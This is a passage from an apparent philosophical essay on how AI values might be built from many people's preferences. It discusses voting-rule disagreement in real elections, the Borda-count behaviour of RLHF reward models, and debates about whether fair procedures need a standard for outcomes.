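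Dowding rejects a conclusion that many readers have drawn from Riker, that voting is worthless if its results are arbitrary. He says that by "arbitrary" Riker meant only that the result can't reflect a true structure in people's preferences, not that it is random or unpredictable. Riker himself justified elections as a way for voters to remove bad officials. Critics including Coleman and Ferejohn objected that arbitrary results would undermine this justification too. On Dowding's reading, they needn't undermine it, because it requires only that officials who govern badly be more likely to lose their jobs than those who govern well.

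A builder of AI values could similarly claim only that the values avoid things people strongly object to. This is weaker than claiming that they express what people really want, and she could claim it even if the rules sometimes gave different results. But she would then be defending the procedure by its tendency to produce acceptable outcomes, and a pure procedural standard isn't supposed to need that defence.

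### How often voting rules disagree

Mackie's claim about frequency is testable, and the best evidence for it comes from the American Psychological Association's presidential elections. Members rank five candidates, so researchers have many ranked ballots from people who had little reason to vote tactically. In *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, Regenwetter and colleagues (2007) counted four of these elections by pairwise majority, the Borda count and plurality. They found strong statistical support for a degree of agreement among the three methods that the theoretical literature gave no reason to expect.

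In a later, larger study, *Consensus in organizations*, Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014) applied seven rules to 12 APA elections, each with about 13,000 to 20,000 voters. The rules included a two-way runoff, repeated elimination and a rule that counts only last places. The researchers found almost no sign of a *cycle*, a pattern in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The rules agreed very closely, especially on which candidates were best and worst overall. The agreement held when the researchers drew new samples from the ballots, including fairly small ones.

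This is far from what theorists used to predict. Many early calculations assumed an "impartial culture", in which every possible ranking is equally likely. On that assumption, cycles become more common as the number of voters grows. But as Mackie notes, impartial culture is the assumption that makes cycles most likely, and even slight departures from it reverse the trend. It is also unrealistic, because people share a world and a basic nature, so their rankings tend to be correlated, particularly on common concerns such as peace and prosperity.

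The APA elections are all the same kind of choice, made by members of one profession. But *BallotRank* (2026) reports how often there is a Condorcet winner, the option that pairwise majority selects, in three much larger collections.

| Where the rankings come from | Number of contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
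| Polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 73.62% |

Rules can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner. The 55-person election had one, and five rules still picked five different winners. But when there isn't one, even rules designed to follow the majority in every head-to-head contest need another way to choose, which can differ from rule to rule. The online polls are therefore harder to reconcile with Mackie's view than the political elections are, since more than a quarter of them have no Condorcet winner. Ties in small groups probably account for some of these cases, though it is hard to say how many.

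Other evidence also suggests that cycles are more common outside mass elections. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes a survey by Adrian Van Deemen, who found cycles in about 9% to 10% of 265 collective choices that researchers had studied. Van Deemen considered this too little evidence to settle whether cycles matter in practice, partly because few studies examined committees, boards or cabinets. In one such study, of political parties choosing mayors after the 2009 Danish local elections, Malthe Munkøe found probable cycles in four of 97 cases.

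The amount of agreement also depends on which rules we compare. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* examined about 4,000 real ranked-ballot elections, roughly half of them political. Repeated elimination and the Condorcet methods elected the same candidate in the overwhelming majority of them. Plurality agreed with them less often. Nicholas Miller, whose work Kurrild-Klitgaard also summarises, used survey data to simulate English elections from 1992 to 2010. Plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of cases, whereas repeated elimination elected that candidate nearly every time.

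Simulations can be less reassuring than real ballots. The research firm Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* describes more than half a million simulated Senate elections based on US survey data. Condorcet methods hardly differed among themselves, but they were consistently much better than the other rules at electing centrist candidates whom a majority preferred, so they must often have elected different people than the other rules did. I would give more weight to the real ballots in judging how often procedures disagree, since a simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about candidates and voters.

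Mackie is mostly right about large electorates choosing among a few candidates, and Riker was wrong to think that such problems are everywhere. The evidence is thinner for small groups and unusual sets of options. Even if the rules rarely diverge, that does not show who should win when they do. In Romania's 2009 presidential election, for example, Traian Băsescu won the runoff with 50.33% of the vote. According to an analysis of opinion polls that Kurrild-Klitgaard reports, majorities probably preferred each of two eliminated candidates to him, and each of those two would probably have lost to the man he beat.

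### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers of AI systems already combine the preferences of many people, often without describing it as voting. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same request and say which is better. The developer uses their answers to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then trains the AI to produce responses that score highly. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends on the difference between their scores:

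P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response's chance rises towards 100% as its lead grows. The formula gives each response only one score, as if all the raters were one slightly inconsistent person. But raters may want different things for reasons that the data don't record. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such reasons hidden context. They proved that when hidden context affects the answers, standard preference learning ranks the responses by their Borda count.

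The proof is short if raters compare every pair equally often. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over all the other responses b. In other words, the total of the win rates that the model predicts for a equals the total of its actual win rates. The right-hand side, multiplied by the number of raters, is the Borda score of a, because a response gets one Borda point each time a rater prefers it to another response. The left-hand side increases with r(a). So the response with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward. If the 55 voters were raters, the reward model would put D first, although 28 of them prefer E.

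Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Their feedback therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the grant out benefits nine students in ten by 1 point each and harms the tenth by 50 points. A Borda count between the two responses then favours leaving it out by nine to one, while adding up the benefits and harms favours mentioning it by 50 to 9.

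In this case the result is arbitrary in more than one of the senses above. It is underdetermined, since a different reasonable rule would have produced a different chatbot from the same raters. It is also largely unreasoned, since developers who adopted RLHF chose a convenient statistical model and got the Borda count with it, whether or not they would have endorsed it as a way to settle disagreements between people. They could supply reasons afterwards, and might use some of Mackie's arguments for Borda, but those wouldn't be the reasons the system has its values.

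The result can also be manipulated. Raters can gain by exaggerating, like the theologians who ranked beer below vodka. The Borda score of a response also depends on which other responses the developer includes. With Dowding's nine guests as raters, a reward model trained on the six original drinks would score coffee highest, and one trained on all ten would score beer highest. A developer could accidentally cause such a switch by generating many variants of one kind of response.

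*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, compares RLHF with alternatives by how badly each method can serve users on average. Distortion is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 10 means that users could end up with a tenth of the average utility that was possible. They assume that each user's comparisons follow the formula above, with her own utilities in place of the scores and a number β multiplying the difference between them. When β is large, a user almost always picks the response she prefers, even if she prefers it only slightly, so her choices reveal very little about how strong her preferences are.

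Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of responding that no alternative would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this bound. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β, twice as high. Developers usually keep the trained AI close to the model they started from, and under that constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β or have no upper bound, depending on which pairs of responses the raters see.

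These are worst cases, so they don't show how an ordinary chatbot treats its users, and Mackie's complaint about contrived examples applies to them too. But they do show that the choice of rule can matter a great deal. The comparison ranks the methods by average utility, which is an outcome standard. Someone who cares more about majority support or the worst-off user might rank them differently.

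*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, recommends methods of the same family for a different reason. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat it on average in majority contests. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. So for the 55 voters the lottery would always select E, whereas RLHF would select D. The paper shows that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery, and in its experiments Nash learning followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard RLHF.

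The lottery is random only when majority preferences do not settle the choice. In Ingham's example, a country can escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. One group ranks escalating first, ending second and carrying on third. A second prefers ending, then carrying on, then escalating, and a third prefers carrying on, then escalating, then ending. If the groups are the same size, each policy loses to another by a two-thirds majority, and the maximal lottery gives each a one-in-three chance. The result is random, but there is a reason for the equal chances, since the three policies have exactly symmetrical support. Many people would still object to deciding on a war this way, either because of what the lottery might select or because they oppose gambling with such things at all.

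For elections, the APA ballots provided a count of how often the rules disagree about preferences that people actually hold. Neither of these papers provides such a count for human feedback. It would be useful, and developers with enough comparisons from identifiable raters could make one.

### From familiar choices to unfamiliar ones

Armstrong hoped that different versions of his synthesis would give much the same values, and the APA elections support him a little. They show that proving a kind of divergence is possible tells us little about how often it happens, which applies to the altruist and her two books as much as to the 55 voters. Agreement in the elections was also greatest on the best and worst candidates. If something similar holds for extrapolation, different procedures may agree in rejecting the worst futures even if they disagree about the rest.

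But the analogy misses an important difference. Every rule in the APA studies started from the same ballots, whereas extrapolation procedures produce the ballots, and the altruist's ballot depends on which book she reads first. All seven voting rules could agree on one result if she votes as an egoist and on a different result if she votes as an altruist, so evidence about aggregation doesn't show whether different extrapolation procedures would produce the same ballots.

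Voting rules agree because people's rankings are correlated, partly because people live in the same world and have similar needs. This makes it risky to rely on the rules for unfamiliar choices. Armstrong expects extrapolation to weaken this correlation by moving people towards their conflicting ideals. If he is right, rankings after a long extrapolation could look more like the impartial culture that theorists wrongly assumed for ordinary voters, though they could look less like it if reflection brings people together.

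The options would be different too. By the time members of the APA vote, they have only five candidates to rank. Ingham objects that Mackie's reply relies on studies of real electorates that cover only finite lists like this one, whereas many political decisions involve a continuous range of options. If an assembly has to choose a single tax rate, and each member prefers a compromise between two rates to the worse of them, the rate favoured by the median member is always a Condorcet winner.

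Suppose the assembly has to divide a budget among three departments, and its members have the same taste for compromise. Ingham cites a series of theorems showing that there is almost never a Condorcet winner in this case, and that if one exists, some arbitrarily small change in people's preferences would remove it. This is because members can trade. One member can give way on a department she cares less about in return for more money for the one she cares about most, so for nearly any budget, some majority can find another that all its members prefer.

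Deciding what an AI should value in the long run is much more like setting the budget than setting the tax rate. It could involve weighing animals, future people, liberty, pleasure and things nobody has thought of yet, in countless possible combinations. In mass elections, the rules agreed mainly because majorities preferred a single option to each of the others. The theorems imply that we can't count on such an option here, though they don't show that every pair of reasonable rules would disagree.

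Some people hope that reflection would simplify the disagreement, for example by getting everyone to see an issue as a choice between more and less of one thing. Group deliberation lets us study this on a small scale. Ingham describes an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in which deliberation did bring people's preferences closer to a single dimension. However, the participants' preferences already supported a Condorcet winner beforehand, so the experiment didn't test whether deliberation can produce one where none existed, which is the case that matters for unfamiliar choices.

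Popova (2012), in *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections*, found that voting rules frequently agreed in 13 of the association's elections, and asked how far this agreement extends to other electorates and sets of options. To study extrapolation, researchers could begin with small steps from people's present views. For instance, they could give similar groups the same facts and arguments in different orders and compare the resulting rankings. Close agreement would be encouraging for procedures that stay near people's present views. It would be much weaker evidence about procedures that simulate centuries of reflection, because the only way to learn how people would rank the options after that much reflection is to run one of the procedures in dispute.

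## What following a procedure faithfully achieves

Suppose a developer picks one of the disputed procedures and her AI carries it out without a mistake. This rules out *execution errors*, which are departures from the chosen procedure, such as misreading a ballot or adding up scores wrongly. It does not affect whether she made a *choice error*, which is choosing a procedure that other people could reasonably reject.

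In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2008) makes much the same distinction between whether a voting procedure is fair and whether people run it fairly. If only men can vote, the election is unfair even when the officials count every vote correctly. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly argues that an AI system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly but still be misaligned because it serves one group's goals at the expense of another's.

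Some choice error may be unavoidable. Riker's argument started from the fact that every voting rule violates some reasonable standard. So somebody can probably object to any choice, though some are much easier to object to than others.

### A misread ballot and a badly chosen rule

A single misread ballot can change the winner of the 55-person election, in which the Borda count elects D by 136 points to E's 134. Suppose the counting program swaps D and E on one of the 18 ballots that rank the options A, D, E, C, B. D loses a point, E gains one, and they tie on 135. If the program instead swaps them on one of the nine ballots that put D first and E third, E wins by 136 to 134. The error hardly matters to the group, though, because the voters are almost evenly split, and a majority of 28 to 27 prefers E to D.

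Plurality elects A when the ballots are counted correctly, even though 37 of the 55 people rank A last and all 37 prefer D. A recount would find no error, and some counting errors would not change the winner. If the program misread two of A's ballots as votes for B, A would still win by 16 to 14. If it read every ballot upside down, A would win by 37 to 18, because A has the most last places as well as the most first places.

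Some execution errors are large. Reading the ballots upside down would ruin the Borda count, giving A 148 points and D 84, the lowest score. In an AI system, one misplaced minus sign could have this effect, and engineers are right to work hard to prevent it. Still, the ruined Borda count elects the same option as a plurality count done correctly.

We can call A the larger error only if we have a way to measure errors. Counting how many people prefer one winner to another is itself a standard for judging outcomes. A supporter of plurality might reply that electing A was no error, because A has more first-choice supporters than any other option. She may be right, but she can't defend A by pointing to the accuracy of the count, because equally accurate counts under other rules elect other options.

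A developer can also make a choice about values while believing that she is only implementing other people's. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of getting an AI to follow normative constraints from the normative problem of deciding what the constraints should be. They class RLHF as technical, along with constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. In their view, critics who call these methods undemocratic have misunderstood them, because either experts or the public could supply the ratings or write the principles. That is true of the inputs, but standard RLHF also settles disagreements between raters with a Borda count, so a developer who uses it has chosen how to combine the raters' values.

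### The benefits of fixing the rule first

Following a procedure faithfully is still valuable, especially if everyone knows the rule in advance. In the 55-person election, an organiser who sees the ballots before choosing the rule can pick any of the five options and find a respectable rule that elects it. If she has to name the rule before people vote, she can only guess which option it will favour.

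Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is an imagined position in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, this ignorance prevents self-interested reasoning because nobody knows how a principle would affect them. The public can also evaluate a stated principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

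A real developer knows more than people behind the veil do. If her surveys show that a third of her users rank A first and the rest split their first choices among four other options, she can commit to plurality in advance and be fairly sure of getting A. She may also be able to change the result without changing the rule, as Dowding's caterer did when he added spirits to the drinks list. To prevent this, she would have to fix both the rule and the list of options, preferably before collecting any data.

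Fixing the rule also makes errors detectable. Anyone with the 55 ballots can repeat the Borda count and find the swapped ballot. If the organiser had promised only to do what the group wanted, nobody could show that she had miscounted. This benefit depends on openness. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that, with few exceptions, current alignment methods allow no meaningful public participation. It adds that very consequential choices will stay closed to scrutiny without the transparency and public involvement found in the legal system.

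Checking whether a list of principles was followed is much harder than checking a Borda count. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how to apply them in a particular case. He cites evidence that the principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial portion of the data in which people label their preferred responses. In such a case there may be no fact about which response follows the principles faithfully, and so no execution error to find. Auditors can also miss real failures if they test an AI on a stock set of responses that differ from the ones it gives in use.

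Even a thorough audit of the process does not address choice errors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses government agencies' use of AI, points out that procedural checks confirm that an agency developed its system in the approved way but do not directly test whether the system's conclusions are correct.

Fidelity may also give the losers a reason to accept the result. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a finding, replicated in legal, medical and economic settings, that people accept unfavourable decisions more willingly when they believe the process was fair. But people can believe an unfair process was fair, so the finding doesn't show that they ought to accept the decision.

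Estlund argues that people sometimes ought to obey the outcome of a procedure even when they disagree with it. After a proper jury trial, a jailer who thinks the prisoner is innocent should not simply let him out, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him privately. Within limits, the verdict binds both even if it is wrong. If people had to obey only correct verdicts, everyone would act on their own opinion of who was guilty, and there would be little point in having a trial.

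Estlund adds, however, that the verdict binds people partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. If courts convicted people at random, he sees little reason for the jailer to pay attention. A particular verdict can be wrong and still binding, but the procedure as a whole has to do reasonably well by a standard independent of it.

### Gabriel's search for fair processes

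No fact like a defendant's guilt determines whether constructed values are correct, so people on the losing side need some other reason to accept the result. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, offers one based on fairness. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept, rather than to find the true moral principles and encode them in AI.

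Unlike Steiner, he doesn't need to deny that there is a truth to find. Even if we became very confident in one moral theory, other people would still disagree with us, and an AI that followed our theory would impose it on them.

Gabriel suggests three ways to search for acceptable principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus of principles that people already support for their own different reasons. He thinks human rights are especially promising because people can justify them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. The second is to ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The third is to combine people's actual views, either mathematically or, as he prefers, through voting and broad deliberation.

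In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop this into a general account of alignment. They argue that two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give an AI too little guidance when it works in many settings and affects many parties. They also argue that both targets have the wrong kind of justification, one that gives too little weight to the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that AI should instead follow principles produced by fair processes.

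Following a procedure faithfully gives a dissenter a better answer than "our theory is true", which she has already rejected. Steingrüber and Baum explain why such answers are attractive. If we knew the right principles, we could justify an AI's constraints by showing that they were correct. Since we don't, the justification has a gap, which giving everyone affected a say is supposed to fill.

Someone who believes that values are constructed can't use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that large groups tend to be right about them. The theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, this assumes that there is an objective fact for voters to be right about, and doubts about whether there is one were part of the reason for turning to democracy.

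Gabriel's three processes can also give different results. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, open to human control and widely beneficial. Actual voters in rich countries, who know where they live, might vote against spreading the benefits so widely, and an overlapping consensus might not cover the question. Each process has a good claim to be fair, and a developer could follow any of them faithfully. Gabriel calls the proposals tentative and says that people can combine them in many ways. Combining them seems sensible, but the developer would then have to choose how.

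### Why not flip a coin?

Estlund doubts that fairness matters this much. If a procedure is fair when everyone has an equal chance of changing the result, then flipping a coin is fair, because nobody has any chance of changing it. A coin is also much cheaper than an election. So if fairness were what mattered most about democracy, we could choose laws at random instead of voting. Hardly anyone would accept that, so Estlund concludes that we must value something else about democracy. He suggests that we expect laws based on people's views to be better than laws chosen by a coin.

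The same objection applies to an AI's values. A developer could draw one of the five options from a hat, giving each a 20% chance, without collecting any ballots. Everyone could watch the draw and easily verify that the developer had followed the procedure perfectly.

Flipping a coin is a fine way to make some decisions, and Estlund explains which ones. He imagines a group deciding whether to hike to the other side of an island. If they all agree about what to do, they don't need a procedure. If they disagree but all recognise the same expert, they can ask her. Without an expert, they might still agree to send scouts and decide after hearing the report. A purely fair procedure, such as a coin flip, becomes attractive only when they have no agreed way of finding a good answer.

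This makes the objection stronger against someone who thinks values are constructed. If there is no correct answer, neither experts nor scouts can find it, so a coin flip seems appropriate. Rawls's pure procedural justice, which has no independent criterion for the right result, doesn't obviously rule out a coin flip.

Estlund argues that requiring a fair procedure to respond to people's views already sets a standard for outcomes, because it says that results ought to vary with what people want. On his analysis, a procedure is purely fair only if changing any feature of the people involved, including their preferences, would leave the result the same. He doesn't object to letting preferences count, but he denies that a theory that does so relies on fairness alone.

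A defender of fair procedures can concede this and say that responsiveness is a very modest standard that hardly anyone disputes. Estlund thinks this is the right way to frame the debate, but it raises the question of why we should stop at responsiveness. If avoiding controversy were all that mattered, we would drop responsiveness too and go back to flipping a coin.

Value construction allows a better reply. The developer wants to construct values for these particular people, but the draw from the hat would have the same odds for any group in the world. It would therefore ignore these people rather than construct their values badly. This reply doesn't require a hidden truth that votes track, and I think it is enough to rule out the coin.

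### Different ways of responding to the same people

Requiring a procedure to treat people equally and respond to their views rules out much less than one might hope. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, an earlier essay, Estlund describes a procedure he calls Queen for a Day, which picks one citizen at random and lets her decide. It treats everyone equally, and it responds to their views because an option with more supporters is more likely to win. In the 55-person election, A would have a 33% chance and E an 11% chance. This kind of randomness is not obviously silly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions.

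"What most people think best" is an ambiguous standard when there are five options, which weakens any argument that voting is better because it meets that standard. The phrase could describe either A, which has the most first choices, or E, the pairwise winner. With two options it would be clear, and the five rules that gave different results for the 55 ballots would all choose the majority's favourite.

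Estlund does identify an important difference between doing what people say and giving them what they want. Suppose you have told a friend never to invite you to dinner just because you would like to be asked. If he works out that you secretly want the invitation and invites you for that reason, he gives you what you want but disregards what you said. Estlund thinks democracy requires doing what people say, partly because reasonable people won't agree about who is good at guessing what others want. That requirement distinguishes an election from Yudkowsky's extrapolation, in which nobody casts a vote. But it doesn't distinguish the Borda count from pairwise majority, since officials can apply either to the ballots people filled in.

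Favoring the procedure that responds to more of what people say would count against plurality, but it doesn't clearly decide between the Borda count and pairwise majority. Under plurality, the 37 people who rank A last could move it up to second without affecting the result. The other two procedures both use the whole of every ballot, yet the Borda count elects D and pairwise majority elects E. The Borda count also responds to how many options separate two others on a ballot, but this isn't clearly an improvement, because it let the caterer's longer list change the winner.

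A rule against choosing an option that loses every pairwise vote would exclude A more directly. But it would go beyond requiring the procedure to respond to the ballots, because it would restrict which results are acceptable for a given set of them. It would also still allow both D and E.

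## The argument that results must select the procedure

The developer with the 55 ballots still has to choose between the Borda count, which elects D, and pairwise majority, which elects E. If she asks which rule is right, she faces an argument that applies to value-construction procedures in general:

1. Several procedures meet every procedural requirement we can state.
2. They give different results from the same people.
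3. No further procedural reason favours one of them.
4. So whoever chooses among them either looks at the results or chooses without a reason.
5. Choosing by results presupposes a standard for results.
6. So either the procedural standard depends on an outcome standard, or the choice of procedure has no reason behind it.

Step 4 follows from premises 1 and 3, and step 6 follows from 4 and 5, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny premise 1, 2, 3 or 5. The 55-person election shows that premise 2 is true of some voting rules, and the altruist's two books show the same for some ways of reflecting. Premise 1 would be false if someone stated a requirement that only one procedure meets, and voting theorists have proposed many requirements. Premise 5 is open to doubt because people can often see that one result is worse than another without a general standard. The philosophers discussed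 below disagree mainly about premise 3.

A procedural reason, in this argument, is any reason for preferring a procedure that someone could accept without a view about which results are better. Fairness to the voters can be a reason of this kind. So can low cost, but being cheap doesn't make a procedure right. (If it did, she should flip Estlund's coin.)

### Many ways to improve one person

Philosophers have mostly had this argument about a single person's good. Many of them equate that good with what the person would want after extrapolation, which they call *idealization*.

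Arthur Ripstein gives a very short version of the argument in *Preference* (2001). He argues that we can't work out what people have reason to do from their actual preferences, and that we can do so from idealized preferences only with the help of independent standards. Many constraints could define an ideal preference, he says, and we can't choose among them without considering their results, which "involves an independent standard of practical reason". Sobel (2009) quotes this passage in *Subjectivism and Idealization* to contrast it with his own view, and his reply is a good test of premise 3.

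Ripstein's view that the choice depends on results is easy to understand. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists some of the available improvements, including greater intelligence, willpower, dispassion, empathy, consistency and coherence. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to forgive her brother, who stole from her, and she already knows every relevant fact. If we make her more dispassionate, her anger may fade along with much of her affection, and she may let the relationship lapse. If we make her more empathetic, she may feel his shame and take him back. Neither improvement is defined in terms of forgiveness, so neither is obviously rigged. But most people who have a view about which improvement suits her probably reached it by imagining the two outcomes.

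Ripstein doesn't think relying on an independent standard has to ruin a theory. He objects that defenders of preference-based theories rely on one while claiming to need no controversial normative assumptions, only formal consistency and the person's own motivations. A developer who says her AI simply does what people would want on reflection is open to the same objection.

Still, the number of possible improvements doesn't establish premise 3. A hospital can choose among dozens of thermometers without a view about how warm its patients ought to be, because some thermometers are more accurate than others. Ripstein also needs the claim that idealizations have nothing comparable to accuracy. The philosopher David Enoch gives a reason to believe this.

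### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch considers someone who learns the time by looking at her watch. She can make this method more reliable by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. These repairs make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But suppose it were three o'clock because the watch read three. Then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", as Enoch puts it in the passage that Sobel quotes. A dying battery could never make the watch wrong, so it would be no reason for a repair.

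Enoch directs this argument at people who think that our attitudes make things valuable rather than detect their value. If they rely on people's actual desires, they get some absurd verdicts, such as that it would be good for someone to drink a glass of petrol he has mistaken for gin. If they rely on improved desires, they get more sensible verdicts but have to explain why the improvement matters. The natural explanation is that improved desires detect value better, which their view rules out.

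Enoch considers other explanations. One is that improved desires give the right verdicts. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could match the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is that people already trust their desires more after vividly imagining an option. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about what is worth having.

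Unlike the six-step argument, Enoch's dilemma doesn't need rival procedures, since it arises as soon as someone proposes one improvement. It also has a stronger conclusion, that the theorist must believe in values that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Step 6 requires only some standard for results, and that standard could come from people's attitudes. So a reply to Enoch could leave the six-step argument unanswered.

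Enoch concedes that his objection is not a problem for a revisionary theory, whose defenders admit that ordinary talk about value is confused and offer a replacement for it. An AI developer can likewise say that she is offering a useful replacement for what people meant by "good", not reporting what they meant. But many replacements are possible, and she still has to explain why hers is better.

The watch example also proves less than it seems to. A starting pistol determines when a race starts rather than detecting it, but the organisers still have a good reason to use one that runners in every lane can hear. Enoch's wording allows for such cases, because he says that if the watch made the time there would be no reason to improve it, "not this reason, anyway". So people who think that procedures make values can have procedural reasons for preferring one procedure to another, but they can't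 say that the one they prefer detects values better.

### Shafer-Landau's dilemma

Russ Shafer-Landau presents a parallel dilemma in *Moral Realism* (2003) for moral constructivists, who hold that moral truths are whatever a certain procedure produces. He asks whether the procedure's starting conditions include moral constraints. If they do, some moral truths did not come from the procedure, and the constructivist has implicitly accepted realism, the view that such truths hold independently of what anyone thinks or chooses.

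If the starting conditions include no moral constraints, we have no reason to expect the results to match our deepest moral convictions. If the procedure endorsed racial segregation, we would conclude that the procedure was flawed. We would conclude that segregation was acceptable only if we were more confident in the procedure than in our conviction that segregation is wrong, and Shafer-Landau thinks that is highly unlikely.

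He accepts that very good reasons could overturn these convictions, but he doubts that we could choose a procedure without relying on some of them. He also observes that constructivists typically recommend their own procedures by showing that the starting conditions and the results fit what we already believe.

Some constructivists can accept the first half of the dilemma because they never claimed to construct everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes Rawls's theory of justice as a local form of constructivism. The theory derives principles of justice from a procedure in which free and equal citizens look for fair terms of cooperation, but it doesn't explain the nature of the reasons those citizens start with. Rawls conjectures that certain principles are sound because we can represent them as the outcome of the relevant construction procedure,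 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy*, but we need some other basis for deciding which procedure is relevant.

Others accept the second half. Sharon Street's version of constructivism uses only formal conditions such as consistency and coherence, so a person's reasons depend heavily on the attitudes she starts with. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, might have no reason not to torture them. Some philosophers consider this a serious problem for her view. They are judging the procedure by its outcome, even though it worked as intended. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard argue that the formal conditions would lead even Caligula to ordinary morality, but their critics suspect them of covertly relying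 on the realism they claim to avoid.

Shafer-Landau's dilemma is less of a threat to the developer with the ballots. "Count everyone's ballot equally" is a moral constraint, but it concerns how she treats the voters, not which option should win. She can say that equality matters whether or not any procedure endorses it, and still judge results only by how they came about. At most, this makes her a realist about equality. But counting everyone equally doesn't help her choose between D and E.

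### A tasting with no favourite

Sobel defends *subjectivism*, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of favourable attitude towards it. In replying to Enoch, he considers only well-being, and argues that Enoch missed the most obvious reason for giving people better information.

Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would have an unhappy marriage. She wants the marriage "as it is falsely imagined to be", in Sobel's phrase, rather than the one she would actually get. If she knew what it would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be for the actual marriage. Sobel thinks this matters on the subjectivist's own view. If getting something is good for you because you want it, we need to know whether you really want that thing.

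His main example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The designer might ask the taster to cleanse her palate between flavours, test her when she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first taste. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like to eat. The test can be double-blind, and the designer needn't have any opinion about which flavour should win. So the designer's reasons for preferring a careful tasting to a careless one are not about the result.

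The designer's ignorance doesn't prove much by itself. Someone who repairs watches needn't know what time it is, but the repairs make sense only because there is a right time. Sobel has a better argument. He agrees with Enoch that the improvement aims at facts that already exist, but he says these are facts about what each option would be like for the person, not about which option is better. It makes sense to want a taster to know accurately what each flavour is like, even if only her preference makes one of them the best for her.

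The same reason can decide between rival procedures. Sobel reports that Bernard Williams required only that a person's desires not rest on false beliefs, whereas David Lewis required that the person be able to imagine the options accurately. Suppose someone would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. If he has no false beliefs about pineapple, correcting his beliefs would change nothing, but he would want some if he could imagine the taste accurately. The two procedures then give different results, and Sobel's reason favours Lewis's regardless of anyone's opinion of pineapple, so premise 3 is false in cases like this.

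Sobel also doubts that philosophers who favour full information secretly choose it for its results. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, which would make the theory a poor choice for anyone trying to rig the answer. This is a good point about motives, but a designer may care about only a few results. She can be fairly confident that full information would stop people from drinking petrol, even if she doesn't know what else it would do.

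One could object that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and the test merely shows her how to get one. Donald Hubin defends a view of this kind, which relies on what people actually want for its own sake and so doesn't need the desires of an imaginary, better-informed person. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch thinks that Hubin, too, must explain why some desires count and others don't. That reply works against Enoch but doesn't refute Hubin. The difference between the two views hardly matters for ice cream, but it matters more for the altruist, because the novel changes what she wants for its own sake.

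Enoch also argues that the usual motive for subjectivism, that my good should appeal to me as I am rather than to an improved version of me, favours actual desires. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because a better-informed appetite wouldn't really be one's own. This reply is convincing about restaurants but less convincing about Yudkowsky's long-distance extrapolation, whose result Fred might not even understand.

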